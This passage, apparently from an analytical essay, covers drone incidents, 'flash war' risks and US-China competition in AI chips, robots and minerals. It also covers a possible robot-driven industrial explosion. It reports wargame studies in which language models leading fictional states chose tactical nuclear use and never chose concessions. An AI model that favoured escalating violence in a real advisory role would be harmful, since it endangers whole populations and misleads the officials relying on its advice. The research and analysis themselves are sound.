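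The collision on 14 March 2023 caused less alarm. Two Russian fighters harassed an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and dumped fuel on it. According to the American military, one of them then hit its propeller, and the operators had to bring the drone down in the sea. Russia denied any contact. The United States protested, published the drone's video and kept flying. Both governments already had strong reasons to avoid a direct clash over Ukraine, so the fact that the drone had no pilot on board probably explains only part of their restraint.

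When a side loses an uncrewed machine, it loses no lives, but the machine can still kill people on the other side. In January 2024 a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan, and the United States responded with strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

### More incidents, but milder ones

*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg 2025) concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. Governments use drones where they would not risk a pilot. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Game of Drones*, gives the example of China, which routinely flies them near islands in the East China Sea that Japan also claims. Rivals also shoot at drones in situations where they would not shoot at a pilot. Lin-Greenberg reports elsewhere that players in another of his wargames were more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft if it was a drone.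 But a government that loses a drone is less likely to hit back than one that loses a pilot.

The overall danger depends on how often incidents happen and how likely each one is to escalate. Suppose a country loses one crewed spy plane every ten years, and each loss has a 20 per cent chance of leading to military strikes. The yearly risk of strikes is 2 per cent. The country then switches to drones, which cuts the chance per loss to 2 per cent, but it flies so many that it loses two a year. The yearly risk doubles to about 4 per cent, even though each loss is a tenth as likely to lead to strikes. If the country lost one drone a year, the risk would be the same as it was with crewed planes.

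Lin-Greenberg's experiments measure the response to losing an aircraft, and the earlier studies he cites find that American presidents, officials and voters are more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. No study combines these findings into a yearly risk of war, so the size of that risk is unknown. Mass production of drones will probably increase the number of incidents, and it is hard to see why it would make each one milder.

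### War at machine speed

Drone incidents have stayed small partly because people had time to decide how to respond. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that they could lose that time. Warships have had automatic missile defences since the 1980s, because people react too slowly to stop several missiles at once. Scharre expects such automation to spread to whole fronts, with thousands of drones on each side finding targets and adapting to each other. A military that kept people in charge of each decision would lose to a faster one, so even reluctant commanders would have to automate.

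Scharre fears a "flash war" that escalates before either government understands what is happening, and he compares it to a flash crash in financial markets. In May 2010, automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by about 9 per cent in a single afternoon, most of it within minutes, before they recovered. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast, but two armies have no equivalent authority to stop them.

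Suppose two drone swarms patrol a disputed strait, each with orders to return fire. One drone misreads a manoeuvre and shoots. Within seconds, the other swarm fires back and also attacks the ship that launched the first swarm. By the time an officer calls the capital, sailors are dead, and the government has to decide how to respond to their deaths rather than to the loss of a machine. Under rules like these, leaders would not have the ten minutes in which Trump changed his mind.

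The argument is plausible, but no such war has happened, and Scharre thinks the change will take decades. Governments can also choose where to automate. A swarm that can shoot down drones on its own but needs permission to fire on ships would be much less dangerous than the one in the example. Scharre sees arguments both for and against the idea that AI makes war more likely overall. Leaders may overrate their own systems, as some drivers did with Tesla's autopilot, and they can't tell whose swarming algorithm is better by counting weapons. But better surveillance makes a surprise attack harder to prepare. American intelligence, for example, foresaw Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

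In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, automation sped up the fighting after people had chosen to fight. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, or about one every four minutes, and both sides used AI to track targets. The article finds no sign that AI played any part in the decision to go to war.

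The same article warns that hypersonic glide weapons could cut the time for deciding on a nuclear response from 15–30 minutes to less than ten, because they fly low and manoeuvre around radar. This is somewhat overstated for a country with early-warning satellites, which can detect the rocket launch. Such a country would mainly lose time for confirming the attack by radar. The weapon's flight path also shortens the warning more than any AI on board does.

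### Language models in nuclear crises

AI could also influence a crisis through advice. Researchers have tested language models in the role of national leaders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that in experiments by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, every model tended to escalate at first, though peaceful actions were more common than violent ones and nuclear strikes were rare. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' answers.

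The largest recent test of this kind is in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games, with 329 turns in total. In each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced what it would do. Both sides then secretly chose their actions at the same time, and these could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

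At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one side threatened strategic nuclear strikes, which would hit the enemy's homeland, in 76 per cent. The table shows how often each model went that far, as a percentage of the 14 times it led a country, counting both sides when it played against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
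|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes. No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions of some kind.

Only one of the three all-out wars was deliberate, and Gemini started it. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of a rule that represented accidents by sometimes replacing a chosen action with a more violent one. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* takes its title from this two-to-one count. Because the rule could only make actions more violent, the games were more violent than the models' own choices would have made them.

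Several of the games also bear on the argument about declining states, because they set a rising power against a declining one. In all of these games, the models gave preventive reasons for acting. But the instructions for at least one side included the line that its opportunity "may not come again", so it is not surprising that the models repeated the idea. GPT-5.2 stayed cautious in these games anyway, and lost all three that it played against other models.

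In 12 games, the models were told that the crisis would end on a certain turn and that whoever was behind then would lose. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its appearances with a deadline, but in only 17 per cent of those without one. It won six of its eight games with a deadline and lost all four of its open-ended games against other models. It seems to have acted like a state that is falling behind and attacks before its position becomes hopeless. But, as Payne acknowledges, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully isolate the deadlines' effect. A model that struck on the last turn also faced no retaliation, because the game ended there.

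### Simulated leaders and real ones

The rules probably explain much of the violence. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. A model that made a concession would usually have lost territory immediately. Payne finds the complete absence of concessions "somewhat alarming", but people playing under these rules might not have made many either. He had no human players for comparison, so the games cannot show that the models are more warlike than people. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also objects that such abstract games offer little insight into how a real crisis would escalate.

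It is also unclear whether the results would hold for other models or prompts. Newer models have replaced the three that Payne tested. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all the games were in English, and examines whether using another language, such as Japanese, would lead to more restraint.

The simulations differ most from real use in making the AI a leader rather than an adviser. American law calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but he worries that militaries already use such models to advise planners. AI Frontiers replies that political leaders are too sure of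 their own judgement to follow a machine's advice on whether to use nuclear weapons. That may be true of presidents, but it is less reassuring about the staff officers who draw up the options presidents choose from.

The best-measured effect is restraint after the loss of a drone, but the evidence for it is limited to seven games, a survey of American officers and a few real incidents. So far, only argument supports the idea of a flash war. Payne measured how models play a game, not how their advice would change a human decision. An experiment like Lin-Greenberg's could test the effect of advice by giving some teams of officers an AI adviser and others none, then comparing how many in each group recommend a strike.

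## Who leads in AI, robots and drones, the United States or China

In late 2026 the United States leads in the most capable AI models and the chips that run them, while China leads in making most of the other things a robotic arsenal needs, such as motors, batteries, magnets and hulls. Each also depends on the other for parts it cannot yet replace, which makes it harder to say which is behind.

### The balance in figures

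The figures in the table come from different years. The research institute Epoch AI estimated the computing shares from the large AI clusters it could identify. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counts industrial robots, and the market research firm Omdia counts humanoids. China's battery and magnet shares come from the International Energy Agency.

| Measure | United States | China |
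|---|---|---|
| Computing power in large AI clusters, March 2025 | about 75% of the world total | about 15% |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | 34,000 | 295,000 |
| Humanoid robots shipped by three leading makers, 2025 | about 450 | about 10,400 |
| Lithium-ion batteries, 2024 | under 10% of world output | over 75% |
| Rare-earth permanent magnets, 2024 | under 1% | 94% |
| Commercial ships by tonnage, 2024 | about 0.1% | over 50% |

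The American lead in AI models is fairly short. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is still ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

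The gap in chips is wider. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, while the American company Nvidia sells millions. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China "probably many years behind" in chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending the government's export controls, so he had a reason to make the gap sound large.

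China installed nearly nine times as many industrial robots as the United States in 2024. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany together installed about 136,000, less than half the Chinese total. Most of these robots weld cars or assemble electronics, but the installations show that China is automating its factories fastest. The figures for humanoid robots matter less for now, because many of those robots went to laboratories, exhibitions and rental firms.

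Chinese companies, led by DJI of Shenzhen, make an estimated 70 to 80 per cent of the world's commercial drones. Neither government publishes its output of military drones, so comparisons rely on civilian production and on what factories could switch to making. China's lead in shipbuilding is also an imperfect measure of military strength, because the United States has more nuclear submarines and 11 aircraft carriers to China's three, and small unmanned boats do not need a large shipyard. That lead would matter most in a long war, when both navies had to replace and repair large ships.

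### Replicator and its successors

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous weapons within 18 to 24 months. She said its purpose was to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said he wanted to fill the Taiwan Strait with such unmanned craft to delay a Chinese invasion for about a month while other forces arrived.

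Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems by its August 2025 deadline, according to press reports. Airforce Technology's *Pentagon must consider force structure in mass drone rollout* reports that the army assigned 300 to 400 drones to its brigade combat teams, which each have more than 4,000 soldiers.

The next programme, Drone Dominance, has a budget of $1.1 billion and buys small attack drones through four competitions. The table compares targets with deliveries.

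| Programme | Target | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | thousands by August 2025 | hundreds |
| Drone Dominance, first phase | 30,000 | about 3,000 shipped by early June 2026, of which the Pentagon had accepted 1,040 |
| Drone Dominance, all phases | over 200,000 by 2027 | not yet due |

Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) reports that only one of the ten companies with contracts, Neros of California, had finished its order. The other nine had shipped about 560 drones between them. A British company with a Ukrainian-designed fibre-optic drone won the first competition with 99.3 points to Neros's 87.5. The Pentagon's *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More*, published later in June, puts orders at the full 30,000, but its delivery figures also work out to roughly 3,000.

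Even the Pentagon's full target of 200,000 drones is small by the standards of the war in Ukraine. Ukraine makes that many in about a week if Zelensky's claim is right, and in about two weeks by independent estimates. The Pentagon wants to cut the price from $5,000 to about $3,000 a drone, which would still be about six times the price of a typical FPV drone in Ukraine.

The Pentagon's largest recent deliveries of drones and counter-drone systems have gone to the Middle East. In 2026, Central Command, which runs American operations there, received more than 1,300 attack drones, over 100 unmanned vessels and more than 24,000 systems for stopping enemy drones, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. The Pentagon plans to extend deliveries to the Pacific and to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command working by October 2027, according to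 ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026).

### The Beijing parade and the American response

On 3 September 2025 China held a military parade in Beijing for the 80th anniversary of Japan's defeat, and showed drones designed to fly into battle beside fighter jets. *US, China race to build AI weapons* (Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, April 2026) reported that the parade alarmed Washington. Three American defence and intelligence officials said the Pentagon had concluded that its own combat drone programme was lagging behind China's. The officials also thought Russia was ahead in building factories for advanced drones.

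American officials then pressed companies to speed up. In March 2026 the weapons company Anduril began making a similar drone at a factory near Columbus, Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. One official said this was part of an effort to close the gap with China.

The parade explains the hurry but not the American programme itself. Anduril had announced the Ohio factory in January 2025, eight months before the parade, and the US Air Force had chosen its drone for development in 2024. China's programme was also partly a reaction. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) describes how Chinese officers first developed their ideas about military AI by studying American projects. So it is hard to say who started the race, or how much of it either government would have done without the other.

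There is also some reason to doubt that the United States was behind. Frenkel and colleagues write that nobody knows exactly which country is furthest ahead, because budgets are secret and many weapons are still in development. A parade shows that a country has built a weapon at least once, but not whether the weapon works or how many the country can make. Officials who say their country is behind are often also asking for money. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed in a Soviet missile lead that did not exist.

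If the Pentagon did see itself as the laggard, it responded by building faster, as Britain did in 1909.

### Scharre's objection

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argued that military spending on AI was too small and growing too slowly to count as an arms race. He compares AI to general-purpose technologies such as electricity. On this view, both sides will have AI, and the advantage will go to the military that learns to use it best.

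The budgets mostly support him. China announced a 7.2 per cent increase in defence spending each year from 2023 to 2025, just under the 8 per cent that Diehl required, and the American budget grew more slowly over most of that period. Frenkel and colleagues report that the Pentagon asked for over $13 billion for autonomous systems, which is little more than 1 per cent of its total request. But official Chinese figures leave out some military spending, and neither budget includes commercial investment.

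Steckler, a former army aviation officer, says the United States military has been slow to adopt AI. Most of its AI still consists of narrow tools that help people sort data, choose targets and plan supplies. These tools sped up American air strikes on Iran but didn't bring strategic success. Drones still need a lot of attention from their pilots. Steckler blames slow bureaucracy, a weakened industrial base and habits formed over decades of military superiority, and thinks only a threat to national survival would remove most of these obstacles quickly. He still wants to keep testing and human oversight, because soldiers will not use weapons they don't trust.

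Scharre's point makes the argument about leads and laggards somewhat less alarming. If a military needs years to retrain its officers and rewrite its plans, a better AI model cannot suddenly put it ahead, and its rival has time to respond. But adoption is hard to observe, and each government may imagine that the other is learning faster.

However, the objection does not refute the argument. A state can fear decline without being in an arms race, and whether its leaders think they are losing the contest matters more than what the contest is called.

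### Chips and rare earths

Since October 2022 the United States has barred China from buying the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The Netherlands and Japan have also restricted equipment sales, and the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines is Dutch. In November 2026 the best AI chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, by then a second-tier product.

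Companies could get around the rules by renting computing power abroad. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the Commerce Department announced on 16 November that shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would also need licences, with an exemption for US-based companies. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The same week, President Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

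China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of critical minerals. Small electric motors usually contain rare-earth magnets, and an ordinary quadcopter has four such motors. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, and within weeks a shortage of magnets forced Ford to shut a car plant in Chicago for about a week.

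Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a truce in October 2025, and China suspended some of its restrictions for a year. In November 2026 it extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, but only to 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China still forbids exports to American military users. American concerns about rare-earth shortages remained unresolved after the two leaders met in September, according to the Greek trade publication InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

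For now, each government has a reason not to cut the other off completely. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that new Chinese controls on rare earths would end the truce. She thinks China badly needs to stop American chip controls from escalating.

Both countries are also trying to end their dependence on each other. The Pentagon has invested in MP Materials, an American mining company that plans to raise its magnet output to about 10,000 tonnes a year, starting around 2028, while China makes more than 200,000 tonnes a year. In October 2025, Chinese leaders called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. Whichever country succeeds first will be able to threaten the other with less fear of retaliation. Neither can credibly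 promise not to use that advantage, so the present restraint may not last.

### How far the oil embargo is a guide

The comparison with 1941 is partly apt because chip controls, like Roosevelt's oil controls, depend on licences, and American officials again disagree about how strict to be. In November 2026 Bessent publicly complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips. A Chinese government trying to judge American intentions may therefore see a tougher or looser policy than the president intends.

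Copeland's argument about countries that expect to lose their supplies also applies here. The minerals truce now runs for a couple of months at a time, so companies and governments on both sides have good reason to plan for its collapse. If Chinese leaders believe Trump's remark about selling Blackwell chips later, they have less reason to expect to be cut off from chips.

But chips are a much less urgent need than oil, because a chip keeps working for years while oil can be burned only once. Suppose China has 100 units of computing power and adds 40 a year with American chips or 20 without them. After two years of a complete cut-off, it would have 140 units instead of 180, so it would have fallen behind but could still do more than before. By contrast, Tojo estimated that the Japanese armed forces would have no oil left after two years without imports.

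China has also been slow to buy the chips it is allowed to buy. Bessent says there has been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 because China is trying to build up its own chip industry. Japan in 1941, by contrast, would have bought all the oil it could get. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, as insisting that the United States is not trying to strangle China. His word carries limited weight in Beijing, but the weak demand for the H200 is consistent with what he says.

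Japan could hope to get oil by conquering the Dutch East Indies, because Japanese engineers could repair the wells there. Taiwan's chip factories would be much harder to use after an invasion, because they rely on machines from the Netherlands, chemicals from Japan and software from the United States. In 2022 Mark Liu, then chairman of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, said an invasion would leave the company's factories inoperable.

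China could still gain relative to the United States if a war destroyed TSMC's factories in Taiwan, because they make Nvidia's best chips and American companies use far more of those chips than Chinese companies can legally buy. That potential gain is a more troubling motive for war than the hope of capturing the factories intact. But China's own electronics industry uses many Taiwanese chips, and an attack would put at risk much of the trade its economy depends on.

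Japan also had little to withhold from the United States in 1941, whereas China can respond to new chip controls without using force, by withholding magnets and minerals. That is probably the largest difference between the two cases, apart from nuclear weapons.

### Who would be weaker later in a war over Taiwan

China has never renounced the use of force to take Taiwan, a self-governing island. The United States has no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan, but American forces plan for the possibility. The table gives a rough judgement of who is ahead on several measures and who has reason to worry about the future.

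| Measure | Ahead now | Likely direction | Who may fear waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models and chips | United States | disputed | either side |
| Ships, missiles and drones near Taiwan | China in numbers | towards China, at least until new American and Taiwanese weapons arrive | United States and Taiwan now, perhaps China later |
| Rare-earth magnets | China | slowly away from China | China |
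| Size of the workforce | China | shrinking in China | China |
| Taiwanese opinion on unification | opposed to it | away from China | China |

The United States looks like the declining state in the military balance near Taiwan. In the wargames Seth Jones describes in *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment* (2023), American forces typically used up their long-range anti-ship missiles in less than a week. Like state A in the earlier stock-and-production example, the United States would need a short war. Yet no American official proposes attacking China while the odds are better. The United States wants to preserve the status quo, which Colby describes as a favourable balance of power, and it can try to slow its decline by arming.

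That response could give China a reason to invade sooner. If thousands of drones and other new weapons are due to reach the Pacific by the end of the decade, Chinese generals might argue that an invasion will soon become much harder. Slow American deliveries make this less likely, because a force that arrives over ten years gives each side time to adjust.

Analysts disagree about whether Chinese leaders expect their country to be weaker later. In *Danger Zone* (2022), the American political scientists Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue that China's power is close to its peak because its population is ageing, its economy is slowing and other countries are uniting against it. They fear that China will act before the decline sets in. Xi, however, told officials in January 2021 that time and momentum were on China's side.

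China's behaviour is more consistent with confidence than with panic. It keeps building ships, developing its own chips and extending trade truces, as a country would if it expected to be stronger in ten years. Xi's public optimism is weak evidence of confidence, since a leader who feared decline would be unlikely to say so. The CIA's director said in 2023 that Xi had ordered the Chinese armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, but that this did not mean he had decided to invade.

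Politics in Taiwan may worry Beijing more than the balance in AI. In surveys by a Taiwanese university, more than 60 per cent of people identify as only Taiwanese and fewer than 5 per cent as only Chinese. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 provides for "non-peaceful means" if the chances of peaceful unification are completely exhausted. More factories or better AI would not remove that concern, and Chinese leaders could decide that peaceful unification was hopeless while their military position was still improving.

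War is probably less likely for now because each country leads in some areas and can reasonably hope to catch up in the others. The danger would grow if one country pulled ahead in both software and production, or if leaders looked only at the measures on which their own country was behind.

### The AI dialogue

The United States and China held their first talks on AI in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations in New York. China's commerce ministry confirmed the talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. During Xi's state visit later that month, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

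The official American and Chinese statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. The American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and puts the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese one puts it in November. Xi said during the visit that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

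Neither government said which incidents the channel would cover or when it would start working. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. He points out that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report such events.

By 4 December there was no public confirmation that the promised November exchange had taken place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) had reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that used AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains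 that promise.

Military contacts have been more regular. Officers and officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The Chinese military commentator Song Zhongping says in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) that unintended incidents could have wider consequences and that regular contact can keep miscalculations from growing. But progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents has been slow because American officials disagree about it.

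These talks could help in a crisis that begins by accident, such as two drones colliding near Taiwan or an AI agent shutting down a hospital's computers. A warning from the other government might stop leaders from treating an error as the start of an attack. The talks do much less to ease a government's fear of becoming weaker later, since a phone line cannot restrain a rival that gains a large lead. The promise of human control would also be hard to check, because a drone that waits for a person's permission looks the same from the outside as one that does not.

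## What a self-expanding robot industry would do to the balance of power

China's production lead still depends on human workers as well as machines. A country can buy twice as many machine tools, but it cannot double the number of people who run them, so its industry grows by a few per cent a year. If AI and robots could do all of that work, industry could build its own workforce, and a small head start might become a large military advantage within a few years. No country has such an industry yet. It would require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most cognitive work, and robots able to carry out its instructions.

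### How robots would build robots

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) calls the growth of a self-expanding robot industry an "industrial explosion". Robots would mine ore, make parts, assemble more robots, and build the factories and power plants for the next round. In the past, a growing stock of machines always ran short of people to work with them, but that limit disappears if factories can also make robots to do the work.

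Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought expect a self-expanding robot industry to develop in stages. At first, AI directs human workers. Then robots replace the workers and build more robots. Much later, machines might assemble products atom by atom. The first stage would favour a country that already has many factories and workers, provided it can get good enough AI. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss these stages in Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*

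Robot production could grow fast because each robot might soon earn back its price. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a $100,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces about five employees, each paid $50,000 a year. After $25,000 for power and upkeep, it earns $225,000 a year and pays for itself in a little over five months. But the $100,000 covers only the robot, not the factory, steel and power station it also needs.

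In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast the whole system of industries could reproduce itself if robots did all the work. He starts from US government data on what each industry buys from every other industry, then adds the equipment each one uses. The table gives results from Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) and two sequels, *Part 3* and *Part 4*.

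| Case | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Today's production methods, all output goes into growth | 9 to 14 months |
| The same, but people consume part of the output | 14 to 26 months |
| Existing and older methods, chosen to suit cheap robot labour | 4 to 8 months |
| Solar power alone, with equipment designed to reproduce quickly | 10 days to a month |

The third case is faster partly because robots don't need offices, and partly because it uses cheaper machines that wear out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment if industry doubles every year, since it will make up a negligible share of total industry for most of its life. The last row covers only energy, and Binder thinks robots and chips could be harder to make that quickly.

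Growth would also start slowly, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to expand at these rates. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder estimates that machinery output could double within months of full automation, but that energy output would take four to five years to double the first time and about half as long the second time.

All of these figures depend on the assumption that AI can replace nearly every worker. Most economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth, which Binder takes as an implicit prediction that full automation will not happen. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but give little evidence of how likely it is. That criticism is fair, but the estimates are still useful for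 asking what would happen to the balance of power if full automation arrived.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose two states have equal industries that double every T months once they start growing, but one starts h months before the other. Once both are growing, the leader's output stays at 2^(h/T) times its rival's. The second column of this illustration gives that ratio for a one-year head start. The third gives the time a leader would need to reach three times its rival's output if the rival did not grow at all.

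| Doubling time | Lasting ratio after a one-year head start | Time from parity to 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 to 1 | 19 months |
| 6 months | 4 to 1 | 9.5 months |
| 3 months | 16 to 1 | under 5 months |

A delay that would hardly matter in shipbuilding could be decisive in a self-expanding robot industry, because faster growth makes the resulting shift in power larger and gives the country that is behind less time to notice and respond.

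The result changes if the two states start with industries of different sizes. If the laggard in AI has twice as much industry, a one-year head start brings the leader only to parity when industry doubles every 12 months, but gives it eight times the laggard's industry when the doubling time is three months. If China's industry were nine times as large as America's, roughly its lead in new industrial robots, the United States would need about 38 months of growing alone to catch up at the slower rate, and less than ten at the faster one. Robot installations exaggerate China's overall advantage, but the faster industry doubles, the more an early start in automation would matter compared with having more factories.

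The two states might also grow at different rates. In Part 1, Binder imagines two equal countries, where one puts all its output into growth and the other puts in half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian governments could hold down consumption more easily than democracies, and so shift power away from them.

An economy's growth rate could also rise with its size, in which case an early lead would keep widening. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) models this kind of growth. If one country's economy starts at 100 and the other's at 80, and the larger initially grows at 10 per cent a year, the ratio between them rises from 1.25 to 1.5 after five years and 3.5 after nine. The leader would not have to threaten anyone or break any rule to widen its lead, so a rival that wanted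 to stop it by force would have to start the war without an attack to justify it.

### From factories to weapons

A lead in factories comes well before a lead in weapons, because an arsenal includes weapons built in earlier years. Suppose two states each have 1,000 weapons and make 200 a year. Suppose one state's output then starts to double every three or 12 months, while the other's stays the same.

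| Months | Output ratio, doubling in 12 months | Arsenal ratio | Output ratio, doubling in 3 months | Arsenal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.02 | 4 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.07 | 16 | 1.7 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 64 | 4.3 |
| 24 | 4 | 1.3 | 256 | 14 |

After a year at the slower rate, the leader is making weapons twice as fast as the laggard, but its arsenal is only 7 per cent larger. Its arsenal reaches three times the laggard's after about four years, or after 16 months at the faster rate. In the meantime, the laggard can see that it is losing the production race but can still fight on nearly equal terms. This is the most dangerous period in the example, and the laggard's position resembles Japan's in 1941.

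The leader could shorten this period by converting civilian factories. Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, from artillery shells to drones. Earlier conversions took time. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 but did not reach a rate of about one aircraft an hour until 1944. Robots could learn a new task from a software update, but a converted factory would still need explosives, sensors, secure radios and time for testing.

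Making weapons early also slows growth. Binder estimates that an economy that puts only half of its output into growth doubles every 20 months instead of every 12. A leader that expects to be left alone therefore does best to build factories first and weapons later. This would look peaceful for a while, but it would leave the leader with a huge industry and few weapons to protect it.

A rival would probably notice the factories. Satellites can photograph new mines, power stations and industrial sites while they are being built, and even Tesla's Shanghai car factory, Binder's example of fast construction, took 168 days. But photographs don't show how good the robots' software is, and some weapons would be easy to hide. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar. A rival might therefore see the industry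 growing but have to guess what it was making.

The leader must also be able to control its robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that hackers, insiders or the companies that build an automated army could take it over. A laggard might prefer hacking to bombing, because a cyberattack could turn the leader's weapons against the leader as well as disable them. If thousands of factories ran the same software, one flaw could also stop them all. A leader that feared hacking might keep people in charge of its weapons, even if that made the weapons slower.

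### Bottlenecks, trade and copying

Some of the usual objections to rapid growth are fairly weak. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because those who did the other 19 could move to that task. This assumes they could learn it and would be willing to do it. Mining is only about 1 per cent of American output, so higher mining costs would not slow growth much.

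Energy is a stronger constraint. Binder estimates that a fourfold expansion of the economy would use up most of the world's recoverable oil. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one. One reader commenting on Part 1 thinks chip production might also hold back growth by the fourth doubling. Binder doubts this but says he has not studied it in detail.

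A country also needs access to minerals and machines, which it may lack even if the world has enough of both. In Binder's model of the transition, all additional production comes from domestic factories. But as long as the United States needs Chinese magnets and China needs foreign chips and machines, either government could slow the other's expansion by cutting off supplies. That would be much safer than attacking, though it could still provoke a war, as the American oil embargo helped provoke Japan's attack in 1941.

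Trade could also spread the benefits of AI to other countries. Forethought's article on outgrowing the world suggests that American AI companies would sell their services to factories in Germany and elsewhere, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Many of the new robots would then be built abroad. Other countries could copy the technology by taking robots apart, training their own AI on the leader's models, or stealing designs. The article tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

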